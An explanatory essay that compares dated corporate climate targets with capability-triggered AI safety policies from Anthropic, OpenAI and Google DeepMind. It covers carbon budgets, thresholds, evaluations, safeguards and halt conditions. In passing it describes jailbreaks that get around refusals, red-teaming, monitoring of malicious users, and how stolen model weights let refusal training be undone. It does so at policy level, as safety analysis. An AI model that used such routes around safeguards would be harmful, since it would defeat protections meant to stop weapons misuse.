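# Dated decarbonisation targets compared with capability-triggered AI commitments

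## What are the two kinds of commitment, and where did they come from?

Dated decarbonisation targets and capability-triggered AI commitments are promises that companies make about a large risk before the harm arrives. A decarbonisation target specifies a year and a quantity of greenhouse gas. A capability-triggered commitment, or if-then commitment, specifies something an AI model might one day be able to do, and the protection that must exist before the company goes further with a model that can do it. Companies adopted both voluntarily, and legislators later wrote versions of each into law. Such a law creates a plan duty, which is a legal obligation on a company to adopt, publish or carry out a plan for managing a stated risk.

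A dated pathway is a series of emissions limits, each set for a particular year. For example, a hypothetical manufacturer might have to cut its emissions 42% by 2030, measured against a base year. If it emitted 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the base year, it could emit at most 5.8 million tonnes in 2030. Most plans also set lower limits for later years, such as 2035 and 2040.

*Emissions in year t stay at or below the target for year t: E(t) ≤ T(t).*

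OpenAI has made a commitment that takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of capability. According to the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" when it can meaningfully help someone with only a basic technical background create a known threat.

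*If capability reaches the threshold, safeguards must reach a set level first: if C ≥ K, then S ≥ R before release.*

Here C stands for what the model can do, K for the capability threshold, S for the strength of the safeguards and R for the strength that the rule requires. The symbols make the rule look more exact than it is. Emissions are measured in tonnes, but there is no agreed unit for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon, or for the strength of a filter that stops it from doing so, so people have to judge both comparisons from tests. The word "first" means that a developer whose safeguards are not ready must wait. A rule that stops training, use or release in the meantime is a halt condition.

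The emissions rule sets a date by which the manufacturer must meet its target, and that date stays the same even if sales double or a cleaner furnace turns out not to work. The AI rule takes effect when the developer's models reach a specified capability. That could happen next month or never, and the developer can't know the date in advance because it depends on how fast its models improve.

The emissions rule also limits the harmful output itself, whereas the AI rule puts no ceiling on capability. Models may become as powerful as their makers can manage, provided that protection arrives in time. It would not be absurd to swap the patterns, but each resulting policy would be very different from the original. A climate rule on the AI pattern would let the manufacturer emit as much as it liked once flood defences had reached a certain height. An AI rule on the climate pattern would set a maximum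 capability for 2027 and another for 2028.

### The climate form: from a treaty to a duty, and back to disclosure

Companies took the dated form of commitment from governments. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, states agreed to pursue efforts to limit global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. The treaty binds only states, but many companies responded by setting their own net-zero targets. A net-zero target sets a year by which a company will have cut its emissions deeply and will remove as much from the atmosphere as it still emits. That year is often 2050, long after everyone now on the board will have left, so the target requires little of current managers unless the company also sets interim targets for earlier years.

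As well as targets, a transition plan sets out what the company will build, close, buy or stop selling to meet them, and how it will pay for the change. *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the environmental law group ClientEarth, traces these plans to corporate practice after the Paris Agreement. Voluntary standards followed, and then European legislation.

The European Union addressed this through two laws. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive covers what large companies must disclose. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers what they must do about harm to people and the environment in their operations and supply chains. In the consolidated text (European Union, 2025), Article 22 of the due diligence directive required large companies to "adopt and put into effect" a transition plan. The plan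 had to aim, through best efforts, to make the company's business model and strategy compatible with the 1.5 °C limit and the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050.

Article 22 also required the plan to set time-bound targets for 2030 and then every five years to 2050, based on conclusive scientific evidence. Where appropriate, these had to include absolute cuts in emissions from the company itself, the energy it buys, and the rest of its value chain. The company also had to describe the actions it would take to meet the targets, quantify the investment supporting those actions, and explain the role of its governing bodies. It had to update the plan every twelve months and describe its progress.

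This put a dated pathway into law, but each company set its own emissions figures, T(t), within the article's aim. The phrase "best efforts" made the duty one of conduct rather than result, so a company that tried seriously and still missed its 2030 figure would not, for that reason alone, have broken the law. The directive required supervisory authorities to oversee the adoption and design of the plan, but did not similarly require them to check that emissions fell.

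The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), commonly called the Omnibus I directive, removed that duty by deleting Article 22. It appeared in the Official Journal on 26 February 2026 and entered into force on 18 March, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The European Commission had proposed the changes in February 2025, less than a year after the due diligence directive became law, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026). When the deletion took effect, member states still had more than a year to write the original duty into national law, so Europe has no record of how companies would have behaved under it.

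In recital 47 of the Omnibus directive, the legislators explained that they deleted the transition plan provisions because they considered them disproportionate, mainly due to the administrative burden on companies and supervisors, and thought they could lead to legal uncertainty. The recital does not find that dated targets fail to reduce emissions, so the deletion is weak evidence against dated targets as a way of managing risk, and better evidence about politics. ClientEarth attribute the outcome to pressure from foreign governments and intensive lobbying by the fossil fuel industry. They argue that the deletion leaves companies with more legal uncertainty, since sector rules and court-made duties of care remain. ClientEarth are a campaigning organisation and opposed the change, so their account of motives should be treated with some caution. They also cite the European Ombudsman, who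 found maladministration in how the Commission prepared the proposal.

Only a duty to report remains. According to Clifford Chance, companies within the scope of the reporting directive must still report on their climate transition plan if they have one. That scope has shrunk, and the EU companies it covers are now those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in net turnover.

EFRAG, the body that drafts the EU's sustainability reporting rules, sets out the details in its revised climate standard, *ESRS E1* (2026). A company with a plan must describe its emission targets, main actions, funding and progress, and the assumptions on which the plan relies. If its targets are not compatible with 1.5 °C, it must explain that too. A company without a plan must say so and indicate whether it expects to adopt one and, if so, when, but it is not in breach if it does not expect to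 adopt one.

The Commission adopted the revised standards on 3 July 2026, and neither the Parliament nor the Council had objected by the end of the scrutiny period on 4 September (Linklaters, *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard*, 2026). Companies in scope must apply them to financial years from 1 January 2027. Some lawyers doubt that the change frees companies as much as it seems to. Çalık argues in *From Statute to Courtroom* that the old obligation has partly moved into disclosure rules and litigation.

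### The AI form: from one company's policy to twelve

Capability-triggered AI commitments are much newer, and they began with frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year and rewrote it in 2026.

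Anthropic based the structure of its AI commitment on the US government's biosafety levels, which require laboratories to use stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic's "AI safety levels" are loosely similar, and call for stricter protection against misuse and theft for more capable models. Biosafety levels set conditions rather than deadlines. A laboratory must have the right containment before a pathogen arrives, but it does not undertake to reach a given level by 2030.

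Governments then encouraged other companies to follow. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish policies of this kind by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Although publication had a deadline, the commitments within the policies would mostly depend on what AI systems could do.

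The standard description of the form is a primer that Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, in September 2024, a few months after Seoul. Karnofsky had helped to develop the idea in 2023 and had been privately encouraging companies to adopt it, so the primer is an advocate's account, though it discusses the form's limits. Its definition is close to the rule above: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." It adds a halt condition, under which the developer will, if necessary, delay the model's deployment or development so that the mitigations are ready in time.

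Karnofsky worked through one example at length. Suppose that a model could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. Two safeguards would then have to be in place:

- The developer could offer the model only in ways that would make a determined person reliably fail to get such advice out of it.
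- The developer could store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run a copy.

The second safeguard matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not deploy or even store the model.

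Such a rule is useless unless someone can tell whether a model has the capability. Developers check this with model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. In the ideal experiment for the weapons example, researchers would give two groups of novices a laboratory, give only one group the model, and compare how many in each group succeeded in making a weapon. No one can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes. Some are laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, but the most common in 2024 were simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on the questions is probably not a capable adviser, but doing well does not show that a model is one.

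If-then commitments were politically attractive partly because people in 2024 disagreed sharply about whether dangerous capabilities were close, far off or impossible. Karnofsky's primer presents the if-then form as a compromise: those who expected the danger soon could expect safeguards soon, while those who thought it remote would be agreeing to little more than a programme of tests. A dated pathway cannot defer the argument, because someone has to choose the numbers for 2030 before the pathway exists. The if-then compromise settles what should happen at the threshold but not how soon anyone should start to prepare, although Karnofsky did expect companies to forecast their models' capabilities and base a timetable for safeguards on the forecast.

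By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and five smaller developers (Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver and xAI) had joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so at least eight signatories had no published policy in METR's count, ten months after the French summit.

The twelve policies also differ in how closely they follow the "if-then" form. All twelve describe safeguards for models in use (the "then"), but METR found capability thresholds (the "if") in only nine. The exceptions were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Nine policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve began as voluntary documents that the companies could revise, though California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish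 such a framework and comply with it.

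## How does a dated decarbonisation pathway work, and what does it depend on?

A company that promises to cut its emissions 42% by 2030 has usually taken that figure from someone else's calculation. The calculation starts with a temperature limit, converts it into a quantity of carbon dioxide, spreads that quantity over the coming decades and gives each company a share. Climate science supports the early steps fairly well, but the size of each company's share is a choice, and the most widely used rule for setting it changed in April 2026.

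### From a temperature limit to a carbon budget

Much of the carbon dioxide that a factory emits today will still be warming the planet centuries from now. Warming therefore rises nearly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

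Because of that relation, scientists can turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit while keeping warming below the limit with a stated probability.

*Remaining budget ≈ (limit − warming so far − expected warming from other pollutants) ÷ warming per tonne, less whatever the world has emitted since the warming was measured.*

*Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) estimates that the world can emit another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026 and have a 50% chance of staying below the 1.5 °C limit. Human activity had warmed the planet by 1.24 °C on average over 2016–2025, and scientists expect pollutants other than carbon dioxide to add about 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C, which corresponds to roughly 360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, counted from the middle of that decade. The world had emitted 213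 billion of those tonnes by the end of 2025, and scientists subtract another 7 billion for feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. These rounded inputs leave about 140 billion tonnes, slightly more than the published estimate.

Better odds require a much smaller carbon budget. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* gives 30 billion tonnes for an 83% chance, which is less than the world emits in a year.

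The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published on 10 November, has the newest estimate. It puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026. The announcement doesn't give the probability of staying within 1.5 °C on that budget. It is probably 50%, because Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) lists the research group's previous budget as 170 billion tonnes for a 50% chance.

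These estimates also change for reasons other than emissions. The IPCC's budget was 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. Emissions account for about 250 billion tonnes of the fall since then, and most of the rest comes from revised science, especially on aerosols, the fine particles in air pollution that reflect sunlight and offset some of the warming. In the latest yearly update, the estimate did not fall even though the world had emitted another 42 billion tonnes, because scientists found less human-caused warming than they had expected. How fast the world cuts methane and other pollutants could shift the budget by about 200 billion tonnes in either direction, which is more than all that remains.

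A budget limits total emissions, and the global pathway sets how fast they should fall. In the UN's version, which Climate Change Tracker quotes, greenhouse gas emissions had to peak before 2025 and fall 43% by 2030. Carbon dioxide emissions have instead kept rising slightly, although the Global Carbon Project expects those from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4% in 2026. In October the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5 °C "inevitable", as Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported.

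If global emissions fell in a straight line from 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026 to zero in 2050, the world would emit about 520 billion tonnes in total. That exceeds the newest carbon budget for 1.5 °C by about 370 billion tonnes, enough to cause roughly another 0.17 °C of warming. Reaching net zero by 2050 therefore now means passing 1.5 °C and returning to it later by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The technology for this barely exists. Excluding conventional methods such as planting forests, carbon removal currently offsets less in a year than the world's fossil emissions in 30 minutes.

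### From the world's pathway to one company's target

Physics doesn't determine how to divide the remaining carbon budget between a cement maker in India and a carmaker in Germany, so someone has to supply an allocation rule. For companies, the rule has mostly come from the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that writes standards for corporate climate targets and whose subsidiary checks targets against them. More than 11,000 companies have set targets this way. Companies, investors and campaigners generally treat its net-zero standard as the benchmark for a credible commitment, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published*.

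SBTi's simplest method is absolute contraction. Each company cuts its emissions every year by at least 4.2% of what it emitted in its base year, the year against which it measures progress.

*E(t) = E(base) × (1 − 0.042 × years since the base year)*

The percentage applies to base-year emissions, so the cut is the same number of tonnes each year. If the hypothetical manufacturer with 10 million tonnes of emissions has 2020 as its base year, it must cut its emissions by 420,000 tonnes a year to reach its 42% reduction by 2030.

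Equal percentage cuts favour companies that had higher emissions per unit of output in the base year. Suppose a competitor makes the same amount of the same product with half the emissions because it invested early. The rule lets the first manufacturer emit 5.8 million tonnes in 2030 and the competitor only 2.9 million.

A target also needs a boundary, and companies draw it with three "scopes":

- Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, such as the gas that the manufacturer burns in its furnaces.
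- Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, heat, steam and cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from the mine that supplies its ore to the customers who use its products.

SBTi is moving to a new version of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard. Version 1.3.1 has applied since 14 April 2026. SBTi published version 2.0 in June and expects to accept targets under it from the first quarter of 2027. Companies can choose either version until 31 January 2028, after which only version 2.0 will apply, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*.

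The new version works in five-year cycles, the same interval that the EU wrote into Article 22 and later deleted. At the start of each cycle, a company takes the most recent year with complete data as its base year and sets an interim target five years ahead. At the end, it reports its progress, takes a new base year and sets the next target. SBTi's *Main Changes Document Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) explains that the old version let companies combine scopes 1 and 2 in one target, whereas the new one separates them. Large companies, and medium-sized ones in rich countries, must also set scope 3 targets.

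For direct emissions, SBTi (2026) now offers three options. A company can follow a straight line from its base year to net zero by 2050 at the latest. It can follow a pathway for its sector, measured for example in emissions per tonne of steel. Or it can set a schedule for replacing furnaces and other long-lived assets, which suits a business whose emissions fall in large steps every fifteen years and hardly at all in between. The NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) warns that, with this flexibility, SBTi's approval might no longer distinguish ambitious targets from those that meet only the most basic requirements.

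### What delay costs

Interim targets matter because two companies that both reach zero in 2050 can emit very different totals on the way. Suppose a firm emits 1 million tonnes a year and has a total budget of 10 million tonnes. If it cuts emissions to zero in a straight line, it emits an average of 500,000 tonnes a year. The budget therefore lasts 20 years, and the firm must reduce its annual emissions by 50,000 tonnes each year.

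Now suppose the firm keeps its emissions constant for five years. It will have used half its budget, and the remaining 5 million tonnes will last only ten more years if emissions fall in a straight line to zero. The firm must then cut its emissions by 100,000 tonnes each year, twice the original plan's rate, and reach zero in year 15 instead of year 20.

| Years of waiting | Budget left (million tonnes) | Years from first cut to zero | Yearly cut (tonnes) | Year in which emissions reach zero |
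|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 50,000 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 15 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 250,000 | 12 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | Everything at once | 10 |

With straight-line cuts, the firm must reach zero a year earlier for each year it waits if it is to stay within its budget. It will be tempted to keep the original deadline instead. If it waits five years and then cuts in a straight line to zero in year 20, it needs to cut only about 67,000 tonnes a year, but it emits 12.5 million tonnes in total, a quarter more than its budget.

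SBTi ran into this problem with real companies. Its older formula in effect asked for a 42% cut by 2030 even from companies with base years after 2020. A company with a 2025 base year had to fit that cut into five years, at 8.4% a year, and one with a 2026 base year needed 10.5%. SBTi (2026) called such rates "increasingly prohibitive" and replaced the formula in April. The new rate depends on the time left before net zero:

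*Yearly rate = total cut needed by the net-zero year ÷ years remaining, with a minimum of 4.2%.*

Direct emissions must fall by 90% by 2050. From 2025, that is 3.6% a year, which the minimum rate raises to 4.2%. Emissions from purchased electricity must fall by 100% by 2040, or 6.67% a year. A company whose emissions are split equally between the two must cut them by 5.13% a year, according to the method appendix by SBTi (2026).

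A company with only direct emissions and a 2025 base year therefore needs a 21% cut by 2030, compared with 42% under the old formula. If it then followed a straight line to a 90% cut in 2050, it would emit about a quarter more over the whole period than on the old path. SBTi introduced the 2040 date for electricity to avoid higher cumulative emissions, but that date does little to limit the emissions of a company that mostly burns its own fuel.

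SBTi had a reasonable case for the change, since a company that thinks a target is impossible may not set one. But the change let total emissions rise while keeping the same end date. An earlier draft, SBTi's *Documentation of target setting methods*, listed a "Budget-Conserving Contraction" method for direct emissions. In the final version 2.0, a carbon budget appears among the direct-emissions options only as one way to design an asset plan. Companies that miss a target under version 2.0 face steeper cuts in the next cycle, but the pathway still ends at the same date, so the extra tonnes they emitted stay in the atmosphere.

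### Four conditions for a dated pathway

This structure suits carbon dioxide because of some particular facts about it, and other risks may not share them.

A company must be able to measure and control the emissions it sets a target for. This is relatively easy for direct emissions, because a manufacturer knows how much gas it buys and can decide to buy less. Scope 3 emissions are much harder to measure and control. Francesco Starace, SBTi's chair, writes in the foreword to version 2.0 that companies set targets in good faith and then struggled with supply chains they could not see clearly or fully control. SBTi now asks for best efforts and lets companies exclude some activities they have no practical influence over. Neither SBTi nor the bodies that approve targets independently verify the emissions data, although larger companies must pay an outside firm for a limited check.

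A dated pathway also depends on harm accumulating. A tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same warming whether a company emits it in 2027 or 2037, so it makes sense to add up emissions across years and treat the total as a budget. Partial success also helps, because a company that cuts 35% after promising 42% has still prevented most of the warming it promised to prevent. Methane fits this budget approach less well because most of it leaves the air within a couple of decades. Corporate targets combine methane with carbon dioxide, while the carbon budget covers only carbon dioxide, so company targets are less closely tied to the budget than the phrase "science-based" suggests.

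A dated pathway depends on knowing, at least roughly, how emissions relate to harm. The top of the IPCC's likely range for warming per tonne of carbon dioxide is more than twice the bottom, but no serious estimate finds that extra carbon dioxide cools the planet. The uncertainty affects how large the carbon budget should be, and governments can allow for it by choosing a higher probability of staying within the temperature limit and accepting a smaller budget.

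Finally, companies need to know what kinds of change will cut their emissions. A board that commits to a 2035 figure is betting that methods of reaching it will exist by then. That is a safe bet for electricity and cars. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar, wind and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. Steel and cement companies also know what kinds of change they need, but some of the technology is not yet available at scale. A dated target can still be useful in those industries, because it gives suppliers a reason to develop that technology.

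### Is climate risk really smooth?

Temperature rises linearly with emissions, but the damage doesn't always rise gradually, since parts of the climate system have tipping points. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system reorganises itself, often abruptly or irreversibly, because the change has become self-sustaining.

The Greenland ice sheet is an example. Its surface is high and therefore cold. As it melts, the surface sinks into warmer air, which melts it faster. Past some temperature, this feedback would continue until most of the ice had gone, even if warming stopped. The Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm, salty water north, has a different feedback. The salt makes the northern water dense enough to sink, which keeps the circulation going. Meltwater dilutes the salt and slows the circulation, which then brings less salt north and weakens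 further.

Scientists know these mechanisms much better than they know the thresholds. In a 2022 review in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues gave best estimates of about 1.5 °C for Greenland, with a range of 0.8 °C to 3 °C, and 4 °C for the Atlantic circulation, with a range of 1.4 °C to 8 °C. They also estimated that Greenland would take thousands of years to lose its ice, whereas tropical coral reefs could die off in about a decade. A few decades above 1.5 °C might therefore destroy the reefs but not a slow-responding ice sheet.

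Climate risk does not rise smoothly, and the carbon budget captures this poorly because scientists subtract only 7 billion tonnes for permafrost and similar feedbacks. This might seem to undermine dated limits, since a pathway that cuts emissions by a few per cent a year looks badly matched to a risk that can rise suddenly.

A climate threshold at an unknown temperature calls for much the same behaviour as damage that increases gradually with warming. Suppose an ice sheet will collapse at a threshold equally likely to lie anywhere between 1.5 °C and 2.5 °C of warming. Within that range, every further 0.1 °C adds ten percentage points to the chance of having crossed the threshold. At the IPCC's central estimate, 0.1 °C corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or five years of emissions at today's rate, so each year of such emissions adds about two percentage points to the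 risk. The collapse would still be all or nothing, but its probability rises gradually with total emissions, and a dated limit on emissions holds that probability down.

A government has to act on the risk of crossing a threshold before it can observe the threshold, because the temperature roughly stops rising when emissions reach zero but does not quickly fall. If the government waited to stop emitting until the ice sheet began to collapse, the temperature would remain at the level that started the collapse, and the feedback would already be under way.

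This reasoning supports setting a limit but doesn't determine where it should be. Nobody has measured an abrupt threshold at exactly 1.5 °C. Governments negotiated the number, informed by evidence that damage and danger increase as the world warms. People may also respond to such a risk less well than the arithmetic implies they should, since groups in laboratory experiments cooperate less when they don't know where the threshold is.

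### What would an AI quantity have to be?

For AI developers to adopt dated pathways in the same sense, someone would have to find a quantity to use in place of tonnes of emissions. Developers would need to be able to measure this quantity before any harm occurred, in a way that outsiders could check, and to raise or lower it through their own decisions. Increasing it would also have to make serious harm more likely, by an amount that people could at least roughly estimate.

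That proportion would also have to stay fairly stable. A tonne of carbon dioxide will cause about as much warming in 2036 as it does now, so an emissions target written today will still correspond to about the same amount of warming in ten years. If developers found a way to get much more dangerous capability out of the same amount of computing, a ceiling on computing would protect people less each year unless someone kept lowering it.

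Accumulation is harder to reproduce with AI. Ten models that each fail to help a novice make a weapon do not add up to one that succeeds, so there is no obvious running total to treat as a budget, and no close equivalent of the firm that uses up half its allowance by waiting. Some of the danger could still build up, because nobody can recall copies of a model once its weights are public. The tipping point argument also works without a budget. If each increase in the quantity raises the chance of crossing a threshold that nobody can locate, that alone is a reason to consider a ceiling, which could have dates.

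The direction of improvement is also less clear for AI than for emissions. A steel manufacturer that eliminates its carbon dioxide emissions can still sell the same steel. An AI company's customers pay for capability, and the knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon could also help someone make a vaccine. An AI pathway would need a measure of danger that is separate from usefulness, because otherwise each reduction would also take away something people want.

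## How does a capability-triggered commitment work?

A capability-triggered commitment requires a developer to notice when a model is approaching a particular level of ability and to have protections ready by the time the model reaches it. This is less demanding than a dated pathway, which needs a quantity that a company can cut year after year. Help with biological weapons is a useful example of how such a commitment works, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have rules that cover it.

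Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, is the oldest of the three current policies. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

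### From a threat to a threshold

Developers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it and what an AI model would add. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and tests must be able to track the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological weapons meet all five criteria, but political persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025, does not.

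For biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic each set two capability thresholds. The lower one is for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen that experts already know how to make, so that more people could carry out an attack. The higher one is for a model that could help a skilled team create something new, against which society would have few defences.

OpenAI's "High" threshold applies to models that could help a novice, and its "Critical" threshold applies to models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. A model also counts as Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. A model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold if a team with, for example, millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds,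 to make a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds protection. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

These thresholds depend on how much a model adds to what people could do without it, so the choice of baseline matters. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold, Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline lets a developer see the total increase across successive models. If it compared each model only with the previous one, it might find only small increases, even as the total became very large.

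### Warning tests and the safety buffer

Nobody can run the ideal experiment with novices, so developers rely on cheaper evidence. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Its biological tests follow the five stages of making a weapon: forming the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can commission slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

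OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around refusals. It also gives the model the best supporting software available, but still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

Anthropic no longer ties its thresholds to particular tests. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a reasoned argument about risk instead. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A reasoned argument is more flexible than a fixed test score, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

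A test that detects a capability only once it is fully present gives the developer no time to prepare. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends a buffer, in which the developer tests the model on tasks easier than making a weapon and acts when the results suggest that the dangerous capability is near. All three developers accept some version of this idea. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Google DeepMind (2025) uses "early-warning evaluations" and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. None of these rules defines the buffer numerically.

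### Safeguards and the halt condition

At its lower biological threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. These include access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, security against theft, and classifiers, which are AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. At the higher threshold, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting biological threats early.

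Anthropic also publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which at the higher threshold are more demanding than its own commitments. There it recommends safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its recommendation at the lower threshold, but does not say this about the higher one.

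OpenAI describes the result that safeguards must achieve and leaves room in how to achieve it. For each plausible route to harm, it must be able to show at least one of the following:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, even with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.
- Monitoring would catch malicious users before they could do an unacceptable amount of harm.
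- Only people whom OpenAI has good reason to trust can use the model.

OpenAI must also choose a way to measure how well each safeguard works. For example, it might measure how long its staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

If the safeguards aren't ready, the halt condition should apply, and the companies differ most on this condition. Under OpenAI's framework, the company cannot release a High model until the safeguards are ready. It must stop developing a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough, which it had not done when it published the framework. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then say so publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

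Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a broader halt condition, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company replaced it in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a significant lead over its competitors but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed only the biological thresholds would not trigger either commitment. Anthropic says it would strongly consider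 pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, also allowed alternatives to a pause. If a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would pause development or deployment "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that since September 2025 Google DeepMind has required a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it releases certain models or uses them widely inside the company.

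### Who decides, and who can change the rule

At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but company leadership appoints the group's members and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together. If their case depends heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose, they must get approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Outside experts review some of Anthropic's risk reports, but they cannot block a model.

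For Google DeepMind, the tracking service ConductAtlas summarises the rule as requiring a designated internal body to approve the safety case before broad release.

| Developer | What sets off action on biological weapons | What action follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A judgement that a model can significantly help novices, or replace scarce experts | Specified protections; a duty to delay only in limited competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust |
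| OpenAI | A finding of High or Critical capability, based on tests and other evidence | High: no release until safeguards suffice. Critical: development stops too | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level, with tests that warn of its approach | Added protections, a recommended security level and a safety case review | An internal governance body |

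A revision clause lets the developer change all of these terms. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year, and its leadership makes the final decision on changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and in May it redefined its higher biological threshold. Frequent revision is reasonable when the science is young, but it also lets the people bound by a threshold propose moving it.

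### How early must the warning come?

A safety buffer has to cover two delays. A model may pass the warning level just after one test, so the developer won't notice until the next. The developer then needs time to build the safeguards, and capability may keep growing throughout.

*Safety buffer ≥ capability growth per month × (months between tests + lead time in months)*

As an invented example, suppose the capability threshold is 100 units, capability rises by one unit a month, the developer tests every three months, and safeguards take nine months to build. The buffer between the warning level and the threshold must be at least 1 × (3 + 9) = 12 units, so the warning level must be no higher than 88.

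| Month | Capability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | The test finds the model just below the warning level |
| 3 | 90.9 | The next test gives a warning, and work on safeguards begins |
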